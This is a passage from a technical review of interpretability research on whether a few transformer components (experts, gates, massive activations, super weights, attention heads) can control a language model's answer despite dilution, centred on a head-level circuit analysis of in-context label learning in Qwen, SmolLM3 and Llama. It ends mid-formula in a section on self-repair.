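Suppose a router uses only the highest-scoring expert, and two experts score 1.00 and 1.02. Raising the first score by 0.03 reverses the choice. If the two experts contribute +3 and −3 to the readout, the switch changes it by 6. Most routers, however, select several experts and average their outputs using weights that depend on the scores. With eight active experts, a near-tie at the cutoff affects only which expert gets the lowest weight, which is at most one eighth. Swapping the same two experts at the cutoff therefore changes the readout by at most 0.75.

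Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the gap between the router's scores for the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts in two models that use eight experts per token, OLMoE (64 experts) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts). The gap was typically only 0.05 to 0.08, and 62 to 79 percent of the gaps were smaller than 0.1. Compressing the models' weights to 4 bits each, with the routers left uncompressed, changed the set of active experts in 40 to 57 percent of cases.

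Most of these changes had little effect on the output. Felicio reran the compressed models with the original routing and concluded that routing accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the changes in the top token. With the much milder compression to 8 bits, routing accounted for 48 to 66 percent, though some of those cases may have been exact ties caused by rounding. Compression disturbs the scores more or less at random, so a circuit that pushed a router toward one particular expert at the right moment might have a larger effect.

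For routing to control the output, the experts must also produce different outputs. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a small card-playing agent selects two of six experts for each move. Its router responds to the phase of the game, but in 83 to 94 percent of positions both selected experts ranked the same move highest. Using both experts instead of only the first changed 1.3 to 2.7 percent of moves. A signal that swapped the first expert for the second could have changed at most 17 percent.

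Stronger interference with routing does change the output of language models. As *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added more noise to the routing, the token originally ranked first fell further down the ranking. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the router's choices with alternative sets of experts for the same token, using reasoning that had led to correct answers. The router's choices were much worse at tokens that the model predicted with low confidence. The chosen word is also easiest to change at those tokens, so a circuit that influenced the router might need to act at only a few points in an answer.

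### Gates also read the diluted sum

The signal that sets a gate comes from the shared residual stream, so dilution affects it too. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that in current models the stream's norm grows with depth and each layer's share of the stream shrinks. Normalization then scales the whole stream down before it reaches any gate.

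*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) considers an idealized case in which the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds a write of length 1 at right angles to it. The squared lengths add, so after n writes the stream has length √(n + 1), which is 5 after 24 writes and 10 after 99.

Suppose a write lowers the sink's score by 3.65 when the stream has length 5. If the rest of the stream always gives the sink a lead of 3, the same write has less and less effect as the stream grows:

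| Length of stream | Drop in the sink's score | Attention to the useful position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.65 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.37 | 7% |

Training could compensate by making the head's query and key weights larger, but this would also magnify what every other write adds to the score.

A threshold has the same limitation. It can turn a small difference into a large one, but it cannot separate a signal from noise of the same size. In the earlier example, the combined projection of the 1,056 random writes has a standard deviation of 0.51 along the direction a gate reads, the same as along the readout direction. Suppose a signal adds 1 when it is present, and the gate opens when the total exceeds 0.5. The gate will be wrongly open or closed 16 percent of the time. With a signal of 3 and a threshold of 1.5, the error rate falls to about 0.2 percent.

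Gates have some advantages over the final readout. An early gate reads a sum with fewer terms. After four layers of the example model, there are only about 130 other writes, the standard deviation is 0.18, and a signal of length 1 produces errors only 0.3 percent of the time. If that gate then releases strong writes, it no longer matters that later layers dilute the original signal. A constant lean among the other writes is also less of a problem, because training can shift the gate's threshold to compensate. A lean that varies with the input remains harmful.

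A small change in score has the most effect near a tie. Lowering the sink's score by 0.37 raises the useful position's attention from 5 to 7 percent in the table, but from 50 to 59 percent if the two positions start level. The effect is sharper in routers. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves that the difference between smooth and all-or-nothing routing depends on how many inputs lie close to a tie. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that the same small error can leave the selected experts unchanged when the margin between selected and unselected experts is large, and replace one of them when it is small. If a write moves each score by at most ε, it can change the selection only where that margin is at most 2ε.

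By this rule, shifts of 0.05 in the right direction could change the selected experts in most of the decisions Felicio measured. But because the gaps are so narrow, any other write could do the same. To control the router, a small circuit would have to affect the gap more reliably than the other writes do.

### Massive activations

In the previous examples, all writes had similar lengths. Trained transformers contain a striking exception, called massive activations: at a few positions, usually including the first token, a few coordinates of the stream become hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues traced how this happens in several Llama and Qwen models:

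1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt. This turns its state toward a particular trigger direction.
2. One or two early layers, usually MLP layers, respond to that direction. In Llama 2 7B, the two readings of certain neurons are nearly parallel there, so their output grows with the square of the signal.
3. The resulting write puts extreme values into a few coordinates. They persist because most later layers write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates.
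4. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers write matching values of the opposite sign and remove them.

Almost any token can trigger the process in the first position. In seven models, more than 98 percent of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions.

After normalization, these values dominate the vector. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates where two are 1,000 and the others are 1 or −1, RMSNorm turns the two large values into about 45 and the others into about 0.045 or −0.045. This nearly erases the details that distinguish one token from another, so later layers receive almost the same vector every time, and attention heads get a nearly constant key. In sink heads, the queries from other positions are closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so those positions attend to it by default.

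In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that massive activations first appear in a single layer and then keep nearly the same direction across layers and inputs. These activations can therefore be seen as a write by one layer that makes up almost the whole stream at its position and influences attention through much of the network.

Training produces these writes despite weight decay. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that their peak size is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight-decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient about halves it. The coordinates depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed had none of their top three coordinates in common.

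But a massive activation at the first token cannot encode a decision about the prompt, because causal attention prevents later text from affecting the state at that position. Periods and line breaks can also develop massive activations. Their states could in principle reflect earlier text, but Sun and colleagues found that they become nearly the same vector. The choice between using a head and leaving it idle must therefore come mainly from the queries at other positions.

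#### Clamping three coordinates

Li tested what massive activations do by clamping the three main coordinates (holding them at zero or at a typical value) after every layer. The table compares each model before and after clamping.

| Model | Attention to start token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 55% → 55% | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% → 71% | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% → 5% | 3.2 → 14.1 |

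Clamping three random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama, the sink disappeared, and the freed attention spread out instead of moving to one useful position. Its entropy rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, equivalent to an even spread over 47 positions instead of 4. Llama's loss then exceeded 11.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks but still broke down, so losing the sink cannot explain the damage in those models. Li suggests the difference comes from architecture, since GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm and Llama uses RMSNorm with a different position encoding. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because it used eight text sequences and Llama was the only RMSNorm model tested.

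#### By-product or necessary part

Researchers disagree about whether networks need massive activations or only tend to develop them. Sun and colleagues reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 by changing where the network normalizes. Perplexity improved slightly, and the sink ratio fell only from 46 to 42 percent. They conclude that massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together because of common design choices.

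In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tried to remove the need for massive activations by splitting the residual stream into two parts. Layers could write to and erase from the first part but could only add to the second, on which the final prediction depended. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the second part developed its own outlier on the first token, smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated on that token. Vemula takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function. However, normalizing queries and keys shrank the outlier and removed its concentration on the first token in the 290-million-parameter model, without a clear loss in performance. Networks may therefore tend to form massive activations without having to.

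### Breaking a network and steering it

The clamping experiment shows how three coordinates out of thousands can be essential to a network, but being essential is not enough to control what the network answers. To control the answers, a component has to take different states on different inputs, and those states have to lead to different coherent outputs.

Swapping a component's write with its write on another input tests this better than deleting the write. At the first token, the massive activation points in almost the same direction for every input, so swapping it should change very little, even though deleting it is disastrous. In the terms used earlier, massive activations are necessary but do not dominate.

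Mixture-of-experts models have a similar weak point. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing a small number of "super experts" made the attention sink in Qwen3-30B-A3B disappear. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, these experts are the main source of the outliers behind the sink, and removing them damages the model's reasoning and coherence. But because these experts respond strongly to sink tokens whatever the prompt is about, they are poorly suited to choosing among answers.

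#### Super weights

The smallest known parts of this kind are single weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reports that removing one particular weight could raise a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. It locates these "super weights" by the spikes they produce in the activations.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag reported a replication in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). They zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and chose weights only by size in five others. The table gives some of the results, including accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

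| Model | Basis for choosing weights | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Activation spikes | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | Activation spikes | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Activation spikes | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Size | 2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Size | 2 | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

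All five models with the original weights collapsed, and none of the other five changed noticeably. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that a large weight is not necessarily a super weight. Qwen's largest weights were bigger than OLMo-1B's, yet removing them did no harm. The five unaffected models may still have super weights that a search for activation spikes would find.

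Further experiments in the same paper suggest that super weights are poor tools for steering. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples, so their role hardly depends on the input. When the researchers trained between 100 and 8,192 of the highest-ranked weights and froze everything else, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 percent, though they ran this comparison only once. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained worked much better, but each number adjusted whole matrices in a coordinated way.

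### Learned mixing across layers

The balance between a small write and the rest of the stream also depends on how the network combines its layers, which some recent designs learn. One of these is hyper-connections, which uses several parallel streams and which DeepSeek-V4 uses in a constrained form. *mHC-SSM* (2026) explains that leaving the matrices that mix the streams unconstrained is dangerous because their effects multiply with depth. After 60 layers, a signal would be about 300 times as large if each matrix enlarged it by 10 percent, and less than 0.2 percent of it would remain if each shrank it by 10 percent.

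DeepSeek-V4 prevents such growth by constraining its mixing matrices so that each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones (*cmHC*, 2026). The product of several such matrices has the same property, so mixing alone cannot amplify a small write, even over many layers. Repeated mixing may spread the write among the streams, but its total over all of them stays the same.

Attention Residuals give individual layers more room to stand out. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as

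input = sum over earlier layers i of α_i v_i

α_i = exp(q · norm(v_i)) / (sum over earlier layers j of exp(q · norm(v_j)))

where v_i is the output of layer i (the embedding counts as the first) and q is a learned vector, fixed for each receiving layer. In an ordinary residual network, every α would be 1. Here, a layer's weight depends on the direction of its own output, so it can gain weight on some inputs by writing along q. With 60 earlier outputs and equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/60. If one of them scores 4 higher than the rest, its weight rises to 48 percent.

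Normalization prevents a layer from getting a larger attention weight just by producing a longer output vector, though a longer vector still contributes more once the weight is set. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on an 80-billion-parameter model with Attention Residuals, notes an exception in which the normalization's learned scale for each coordinate can bring back some differences in length.

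Trained networks do favor one source. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) found maximum weights of about 0.6, more than all the other weights combined, in their version, which applies attention to the change each layer makes. Chen and colleagues introduced Attention Residuals to counter dilution, and they found more uniform output sizes across depth in a 48-billion-parameter model. They also report consistent but modest improvements in performance, with about 4 percent more computation in training and 2 percent more in use.

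These weights apply to the output of a whole layer, or in the AliceAI model to the combined output of up to four transformer blocks. A circuit of a few neurons gets the same weight as everything else in that output, so a larger weight can increase its influence relative to other layers but not relative to the other components in the same output.

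## One answer traced through three language models

So far, the evidence for dilution and for control has come from different models and tasks. In November 2026, Gao and Gao measured both in the same networks by tracing one word of output back through the attention heads that produced it. They found a single direction that opens a group of heads, and two heads that strongly influence the answer, but no head that directly writes more than a small part of it.

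### Sentences with invented labels

The task is to learn a labeling rule from examples in the prompt. Each example is a sentence, an arrow and a label. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then end with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. The pairing is arbitrary, so the model cannot have memorized it in training. Most of the results below come from prompts with twelve examples, six for each class.

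The researchers score each prompt by its margin:

margin = log p(correct label) − log p(other label)

Margins calculated with natural logarithms are measured in nats. Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, had an average margin of 0.68 nats, which makes the correct label about twice as likely as the other one. Replacing the final sentence with one from the other class lowers the original label's margin by 1.33 nats, to −0.65, which makes the other label about twice as likely.

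Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads in 36 layers, SmolLM3-3B has 576 heads, and Llama 3.2 3B has 672. All three are base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. The results below are for Qwen unless another model is named.

To test a group of heads, Gao and Gao either replaced its output with an average or swapped in its output from a nearly identical prompt. They repeated each test on random heads from the same layers, and compared each direction with a random one of the same length. They chose the heads using one set of prompts and confirmed the result on another. They also replaced the sentence in an example with another of the same class. Swapping in internal states from the resulting prompt moved the margin by at most 0.06 nats, so the larger effects reflect the class of a sentence and not its wording.

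### From the examples to the answer

The computation resembles an induction head that matches classes instead of exact tokens:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each example's sentence to the position of its label.
2. At the final arrow, other heads encode the class of the new sentence.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety reader heads attend from the arrow to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels.
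4. Later heads and MLP layers turn the copied information into logits, while a group of "brake" heads pushes against the most recent label.

The first step shows a pattern that recurs later. For each task, heads in the middle layers write the class along a single direction. The top twenty together account for 64 to 92 percent of the effect, but none accounts for more than 5 percent, and removing six of them did no more harm than removing six random heads.

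Gao and Gao also added a signal along this direction by hand. Qwen could not learn to classify words by parity, however many examples it saw, because it never represented parity in a usable form. When they added a class direction at the matching labels and at the final arrow, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 percent. The rest of the circuit could evidently use a signal that the model did not produce on its own.

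In SmolLM3, the signal also had more effect when it was spread over several layers. Adding a fixed amount of the direction at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while splitting the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the gain from one layer to 0.20 but increased the gain from four layers to 0.69.

### A direction that opens the readers

The model looks up a label reliably only if labels repeat in the prompt. It gave the correct label about 20 percent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. When no label repeats, the readers' attention tends to stay on the sink, here the first token.

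A single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow carries this signal. At layer 23, the projection onto this direction was about +18 for prompts with repeated labels and about −21 for matched prompts without repeats. The sign was correct for every held-out pair.

Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels, and heads in layers 20 to 23 gather their signals at the arrow. Disabling the sixteen detectors lowered the projection from +18.3 to −0.3, while disabling sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The drop accounts for about half of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from.

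They then added the gate direction to prompts without repeats, at the strength the model itself uses. In three strong readers, this lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65. A drop of 3.65 multiplies the ratio of attention on the matching labels to attention on the sink by about 38. Random directions changed the score by at most 0.2.

The gate direction aligns only weakly with the direction each reader uses to score the sink. Over 89 heads, the average cosine was 0.03 in magnitude, about twice what chance would give, and the clearest individual heads reached about 0.1. One direction can still shift many heads together because these weak alignments mostly have the same sign.

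The gate mainly controls whether the readers retrieve a label and has much less effect on which one. Adding the gate widened the score gap between matching and non-matching labels by only 0.34 to 0.48. A circuit that controlled this gate could therefore suppress the use of the examples, but it would need another way to choose between "foo" and "bar".

#### The unexplained part of the gate's effect

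The direction has a weaker effect on the answer than on attention. In one test on Qwen3-4B, adding the direction raised the margin by only 0.25 nats, with a 95 percent interval that included zero. Adding twice as much raised it by 0.78. Subtracting the direction from prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin by 0.72. In Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, adding the direction once had clearer effects, of 1.75, 0.95 and 1.11 nats.

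Gao and Gao tested the route through the readers by disabling the repeat detectors and adding the gate direction back. On prompts without repeats, this left the margin 0.58 nats above normal. Removing the direction only from the input to twenty readers' queries reduced that increase to 0.43. When they added twice as much of the direction, the same removal reduced the increase from 0.90 to 0.61. They estimate that a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passes through those queries, though another run gave about half.

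The rest of the effect has no known route. Removing the direction from the queries of every head from layer 23 upward reversed no more of the effect than removing it from the twenty readers. Removing it from the MLP layers' inputs did no more than removing a random direction. Many other heads might each respond weakly, or the readers might retain the signal in a form that this test does not remove.

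#### When training produces a gate

Gao and Gao trained small transformers (3.4 million parameters) on a synthetic version of the task to see whether training would produce the same parts again, including the gate.

In the first six runs, the models learned to look up labels but developed no gate. Looking up a label was always correct in their training data, so a gate would not have helped. The researchers then changed the data so that looking up a label never helped when no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this version of the task, and all four developed a gate.

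In two of those runs, pushing a prompt with repeated labels along the gate direction reduced the margin from about 9 nats to about 1, while a random push reduced it only to 6 or 7. In the other two, the same push had no clear effect, although the opposite push raised the margin on prompts without repeats. Training can produce a strong switch when the task rewards one, but even in these tiny models, a single direction did not fully account for the switch.

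### Two heads that encode the new sentence

The strongest evidence for control by a few components comes from two heads in layers 22 and 23, which Gao and Gao call query heads. These heads encode the class of the new sentence at the final arrow. When the researchers replaced only these two heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose final sentence belonged to the other class, the margin fell by 0.53 nats, 40 percent of the 1.33 nats produced by changing the sentence itself. Replacing the outputs of random pairs of heads from the same layers changed the margin by less than 0.05 nats.

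The two heads exert this influence almost entirely by changing which labels later heads attend to. When the researchers held the attention queries of layers 24 to 35 at their original values, the effect shrank to 0.04. About 64 percent of the squared length of what the two heads write lies in the subspace that the readers in layers 24 to 29 use to match classes, compared with 4 percent for a random subspace of the same size. Holding the last MLP layers fixed increased the effect from 0.53 to 0.66, so these layers normally counteract part of it.

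Still, the pair does not dominate the answer in the sense defined earlier, since the rest of the network accounts for the other 0.80 nats of the swing. The pair is also usually not enough to reverse the choice, because a change of −0.53 to an average margin of 0.68 leaves the correct label slightly ahead.

Removing one of these heads lowers the margin by 0.14 nats, and removing the other lowers it by 0.12. These are the two largest drops Gao and Gao found from removing a single head in the model, and they add up to half the effect of the swap. The swap should move the margin about twice as far because it replaces evidence for the correct class with evidence for the wrong class, while removal replaces that evidence with an average.

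### How many heads write the answer

Gao and Gao also applied direct logit attribution to the margin. The components' contributions added up to the model's margin with an average error below 0.05 nats. The table leaves out some small terms.

| Source | Contribution to margin | Change when the final sentence switches class |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
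| Late MLP layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Most readers are in layers 21 to 29, so they write little of the answer directly. Heads in the last six layers write most of it, partly from what the readers have copied.

Across all layers, 14 heads supply half of the direct swing and 46 supply 80 percent. These figures could support either side of the dilution debate. The 14 heads are just over 1 percent of the model's heads, but they contribute less than 0.05 nats each on average, and no head in the model contributes more than 0.2.

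#### The gain bound

The limit on each head's direct contribution implies a minimum number of heads. Let m_i be the total attention that head i places on the matching labels, and let Δv be the difference between the residual streams it reads there for the two possible labels. Let W_i be the product of the head's output and value matrices, r the readout direction, and σ the final normalization scale.

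1. The head's contribution to the margin is c_i = m_i (W_i Δv · r) / σ.
2. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so c_i ≤ m_i ‖W_i Δv‖ ‖r‖ / σ.
3. If this limit is at most β for every head, n heads together contribute at most nβ.
4. To produce a margin M by direct contributions, the model therefore needs at least M/β heads, rounded up.

If each head can contribute at most β = 0.2 nats in either direction, a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads, and the average margin of 0.68 requires at least four. A swing of 1.33 also requires at least four, because one head can produce a swing of up to 0.4 by going from +0.2 to −0.2.

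More examples barely raise a head's limit, because each reader's total attention to the matching labels stays nearly constant. One strong reader placed 18 percent of its attention on six matching labels and 19 percent on nine.

The bound covers only direct contributions, and the two query heads have most of their influence through other heads. Gao and Gao's inference from the bound, that no single head can be responsible for the answer, is therefore too strong as a general claim about control. The value of 0.2 is also a measurement of one trained model, not a limit set by the architecture. In the small transformers trained from scratch, one or two readers in the last layer were enough to produce margins near 10 nats.

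A test of whether the bound matters in practice was inconclusive. The researchers predicted that removing the seven largest direct writers in the late layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, but the interval ranged from a decrease of 0.56 to an increase of 0.24.

### Why three strong readers cannot replace seventeen others

Removing one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers lowered it by 0.74 nats, enough to eliminate the average preference for the correct label. Removing twenty random heads had almost no effect.

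The same twenty readers also account for most of the effect of changing an example. With rare words such as "zorp" as labels, changing the class of one example's sentence lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Swapping in only the twenty readers' outputs from the changed prompt lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60 percent of the full effect. About a quarter of the readers' contribution then passed through late attention heads, about 40 percent through late MLP layers, and the rest went directly to the logits.

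If the model needs many readers only because each one writes weakly, strengthening a few should make the others unnecessary. Gao and Gao tested this with three readers. The table gives the change in margin from the normal model.

| Intervention | Labels like "zorp" | Labels like "foo" |
|---|---|---|
| Double the output of three readers | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Double the output of three random heads | +0.04 | +0.03 |
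| Remove the other seventeen readers | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Remove the seventeen and quadruple the three | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Quadrupling the output of the three readers recovered about half of the loss with one kind of label and very little with the other. Multiplying it by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the seventeen carry information that the three lack. But an eightfold increase also harmed the model when all the readers were present, so part of the failure may come from pushing the network into a state it never normally enters.

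A small circuit therefore cannot always make up for having few components by writing more strongly. Some of the other components here hold part of the evidence, whereas the calculation with one aligned write treated them as noise to overcome.

#### The brake heads

Twenty-four heads in layers 22 to 34 push against the label that appeared most recently. Removing all of them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, to about three times its normal value, but removing any one of them raised it by at most 0.13. Removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The 24 original heads are an example of writes that are individually weak but coherent.

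Removing the brakes raises the correct label's average margin, but it also biases the model toward whichever label came last. The readers themselves give later examples more weight, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 in score between the first and last, and the brakes offset this bias. It is unclear how training sets the brakes' strength. Fine-tuning on prompts with many examples left them unchanged and made the readers about three times as important, although Gao and Gao had expected it to strengthen the brakes.

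### Few directions can have many writers

A decision can lie along one direction in the residual stream even if many components write along it. Finding that only a few directions matter therefore does not imply that only a few components matter, or vice versa.

When many heads write along the same direction, deleting one may have little effect even though steering along that direction can have a large one. Suppose twenty heads each add 0.05 along a direction. Deleting one removes 5 percent of the signal, so the output hardly changes. A steering vector of length 1 along the same direction adds as much as all twenty heads combined, so the output may change a great deal. If the steering vector works, that is good evidence that its direction matters, but it does not show that any single component can write that strongly.

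Interpretability tools that look for directions use the same fact. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note that a feature spread across heads "still writes to one net direction", so a method that learns output directions can in principle isolate it. Overlap between heads also seems common. According to *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), 39.1 percent of the dimensions of attention outputs were enough to recover more than 99 percent of the performance lost when those outputs were removed. For MLP outputs, it took 95.3 percent of the dimensions.

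But components with the same function do not always share a direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that heads involved in attending to the previous token largely write to different subspaces, although it describes the overall evidence as weak. Many components outside attention can also contribute to an answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

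Gao and Gao suggest that the number of writers depends on how much output a step requires. Two heads can do much of the encoding of the new sentence because other heads only have to read the result. Producing the logits requires a larger output, so the model adds up the outputs of many heads. On this view, a small circuit would be most likely to gain control early in the chain, by changing what the readers attend to, and much less likely to outweigh the other heads at the output. This fits their results in Qwen, but they leave open why training spread the readers' work as it did.

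Larger models also seem to spread the reading more widely. From the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 8-billion one, the number of readers rose from 70 to 103, and the largest effect of any one reader fell from 22 to 15 percent of the margin.

#### How small the circuit is

To test whether the heads they had identified were sufficient, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of all other heads at the final arrow with outputs from another prompt. They left the rest of the prompt's processing intact and kept the late MLP layers. With 79 heads, the model retained roughly half to 60 percent of its margin. With 189 heads, about one in six, the margin was larger than in the full model, because many of the replaced heads had been reducing it.

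The result depends heavily on which outputs are used as replacements. When the replacements were average outputs from ordinary text instead, a set of 67 identified heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all. These replacements were so unlike the normal outputs that the test no longer separated useful heads from useless ones.

### Differences between the three models

All three models use the same general procedure but distribute the work differently. Ranges in the table cover different labels or doses.

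| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the new sentence | Two heads carry 40% | Spread over more heads | Spread over layers 10–27 |
| Effect of a changed example carried by twenty readers | 57–60% | All | 45–54% |
| Readers' effect passing through late attention | 25–35% | 18–36% | None |
| Gate's effect passing through readers' queries | 26–32% | 12–46% | 37–79% |

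The two query heads, the best example of control by a few components, are therefore specific to Qwen. In SmolLM3, no pair of heads accounts for as much as 40 percent of the effect.

The gate also varies between models. Llama still produced a label in 67 percent of prompts without repeats, compared with 10 percent for Qwen. Disabling the repeat detectors shifted the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but changed the answer as predicted only in Qwen. The researchers think these heads carry other information in SmolLM3 and Llama.

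Llama shows most clearly that testing heads one at a time can miss the effect of a group. Of 288 heads in the upper layers, none individually changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. But removing the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Removing the top 20 readers lowered it by 0.56 nats, while removing random heads had no effect.

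### Labels with meanings and other kinds of prompts

Invented labels have no ordinary meanings to compete with the examples. When Gao and Gao used pairs of ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, Qwen3-4B's margin in favor of following the examples was 5.40 nats if the labels matched their meanings and only 0.35 nats if the labels were swapped. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87 nats, comes from following the examples. Half the difference, 2.52 nats, comes from following the words' meanings, and most of it originates outside the circuit.

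When the labels are exchanged, the examples have only slightly more influence than the labels' meanings, so a modest change in either could reverse the answer. The margin varies with model size and was −0.03 nats in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and +1.05 in the 8-billion one.

The task is narrow even with real words. It uses short sentences, two classes and labels that are mostly one token long, and the study does not cover long answers or instructions. A formula for the readers' attention that fitted prompts with twelve examples failed on prompts with eighteen. The main models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest has 8 billion. However, the circuit survived some further training. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the same 189 heads alone kept 79 percent of the part of the margin that follows the examples.

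A head's role in one task may be only a small part of what it does. Luger and colleagues found that a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 known for measuring the width of lines also connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, and connects the pieces of long words. Changing a head to control one answer could therefore disturb unrelated behavior.

A successful swap between nearly identical prompts also does not show that a head's output would have the same effect elsewhere. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether attention heads' outputs could carry a computation into a different prompt in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. None of the heads tested transferred the computation cleanly in the combinations of model and task that received the full test. The same method recovered known signals when the receiving prompt left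 the task open, which suggests that overriding a task already set by the prompt is harder than supplying a missing one.

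## What works against control by a few components

A small circuit can influence an answer by writing along the readout direction or by controlling a gate. However, later layers may compensate for a change, some components routinely write against others, and training adjusts the weights that produce wrong answers. These obstacles make control by a few components harder, but none prevents it in every case.

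### Repair after a deletion

The first clear case of compensation came from GPT-2 Small, on the earlier task in which the model has to name Mary as the person John gives something to. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that removing all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 5 percent, because other heads began to copy the name. The paper identified eight of these backup heads. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), one of them contributes +0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and +0.21 once the name movers are removed.

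McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the logit. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect.

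Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single heads on ordinary text and found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head. Some of the repair came from the final normalization alone. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization scales up everything that remains. By their rough estimate, this offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

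They traced another part of the repair to a few neurons. In Llama 7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, one neuron often made up for a tenth of what a removed head had contributed. They also observed informally that induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to be repaired. If this holds, the network may compensate less for a circuit that acts early, by changing what other heads attend to, than for one that writes the answer directly.

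### Opposition that is already there

This kind of repair can happen without a backup switching on. Suppose one component adds 1 to the readout and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of +0.3. Deleting the first component also removes the response, so the readout falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The network appears to repair 70 percent of the damage because the later component no longer subtracts 0.7.

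Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this accounts for most self-repair. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each model, which they call the core, that strongly affected the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they set it to a series of values on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite version of the statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the verdict:

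contribution = own + γλ

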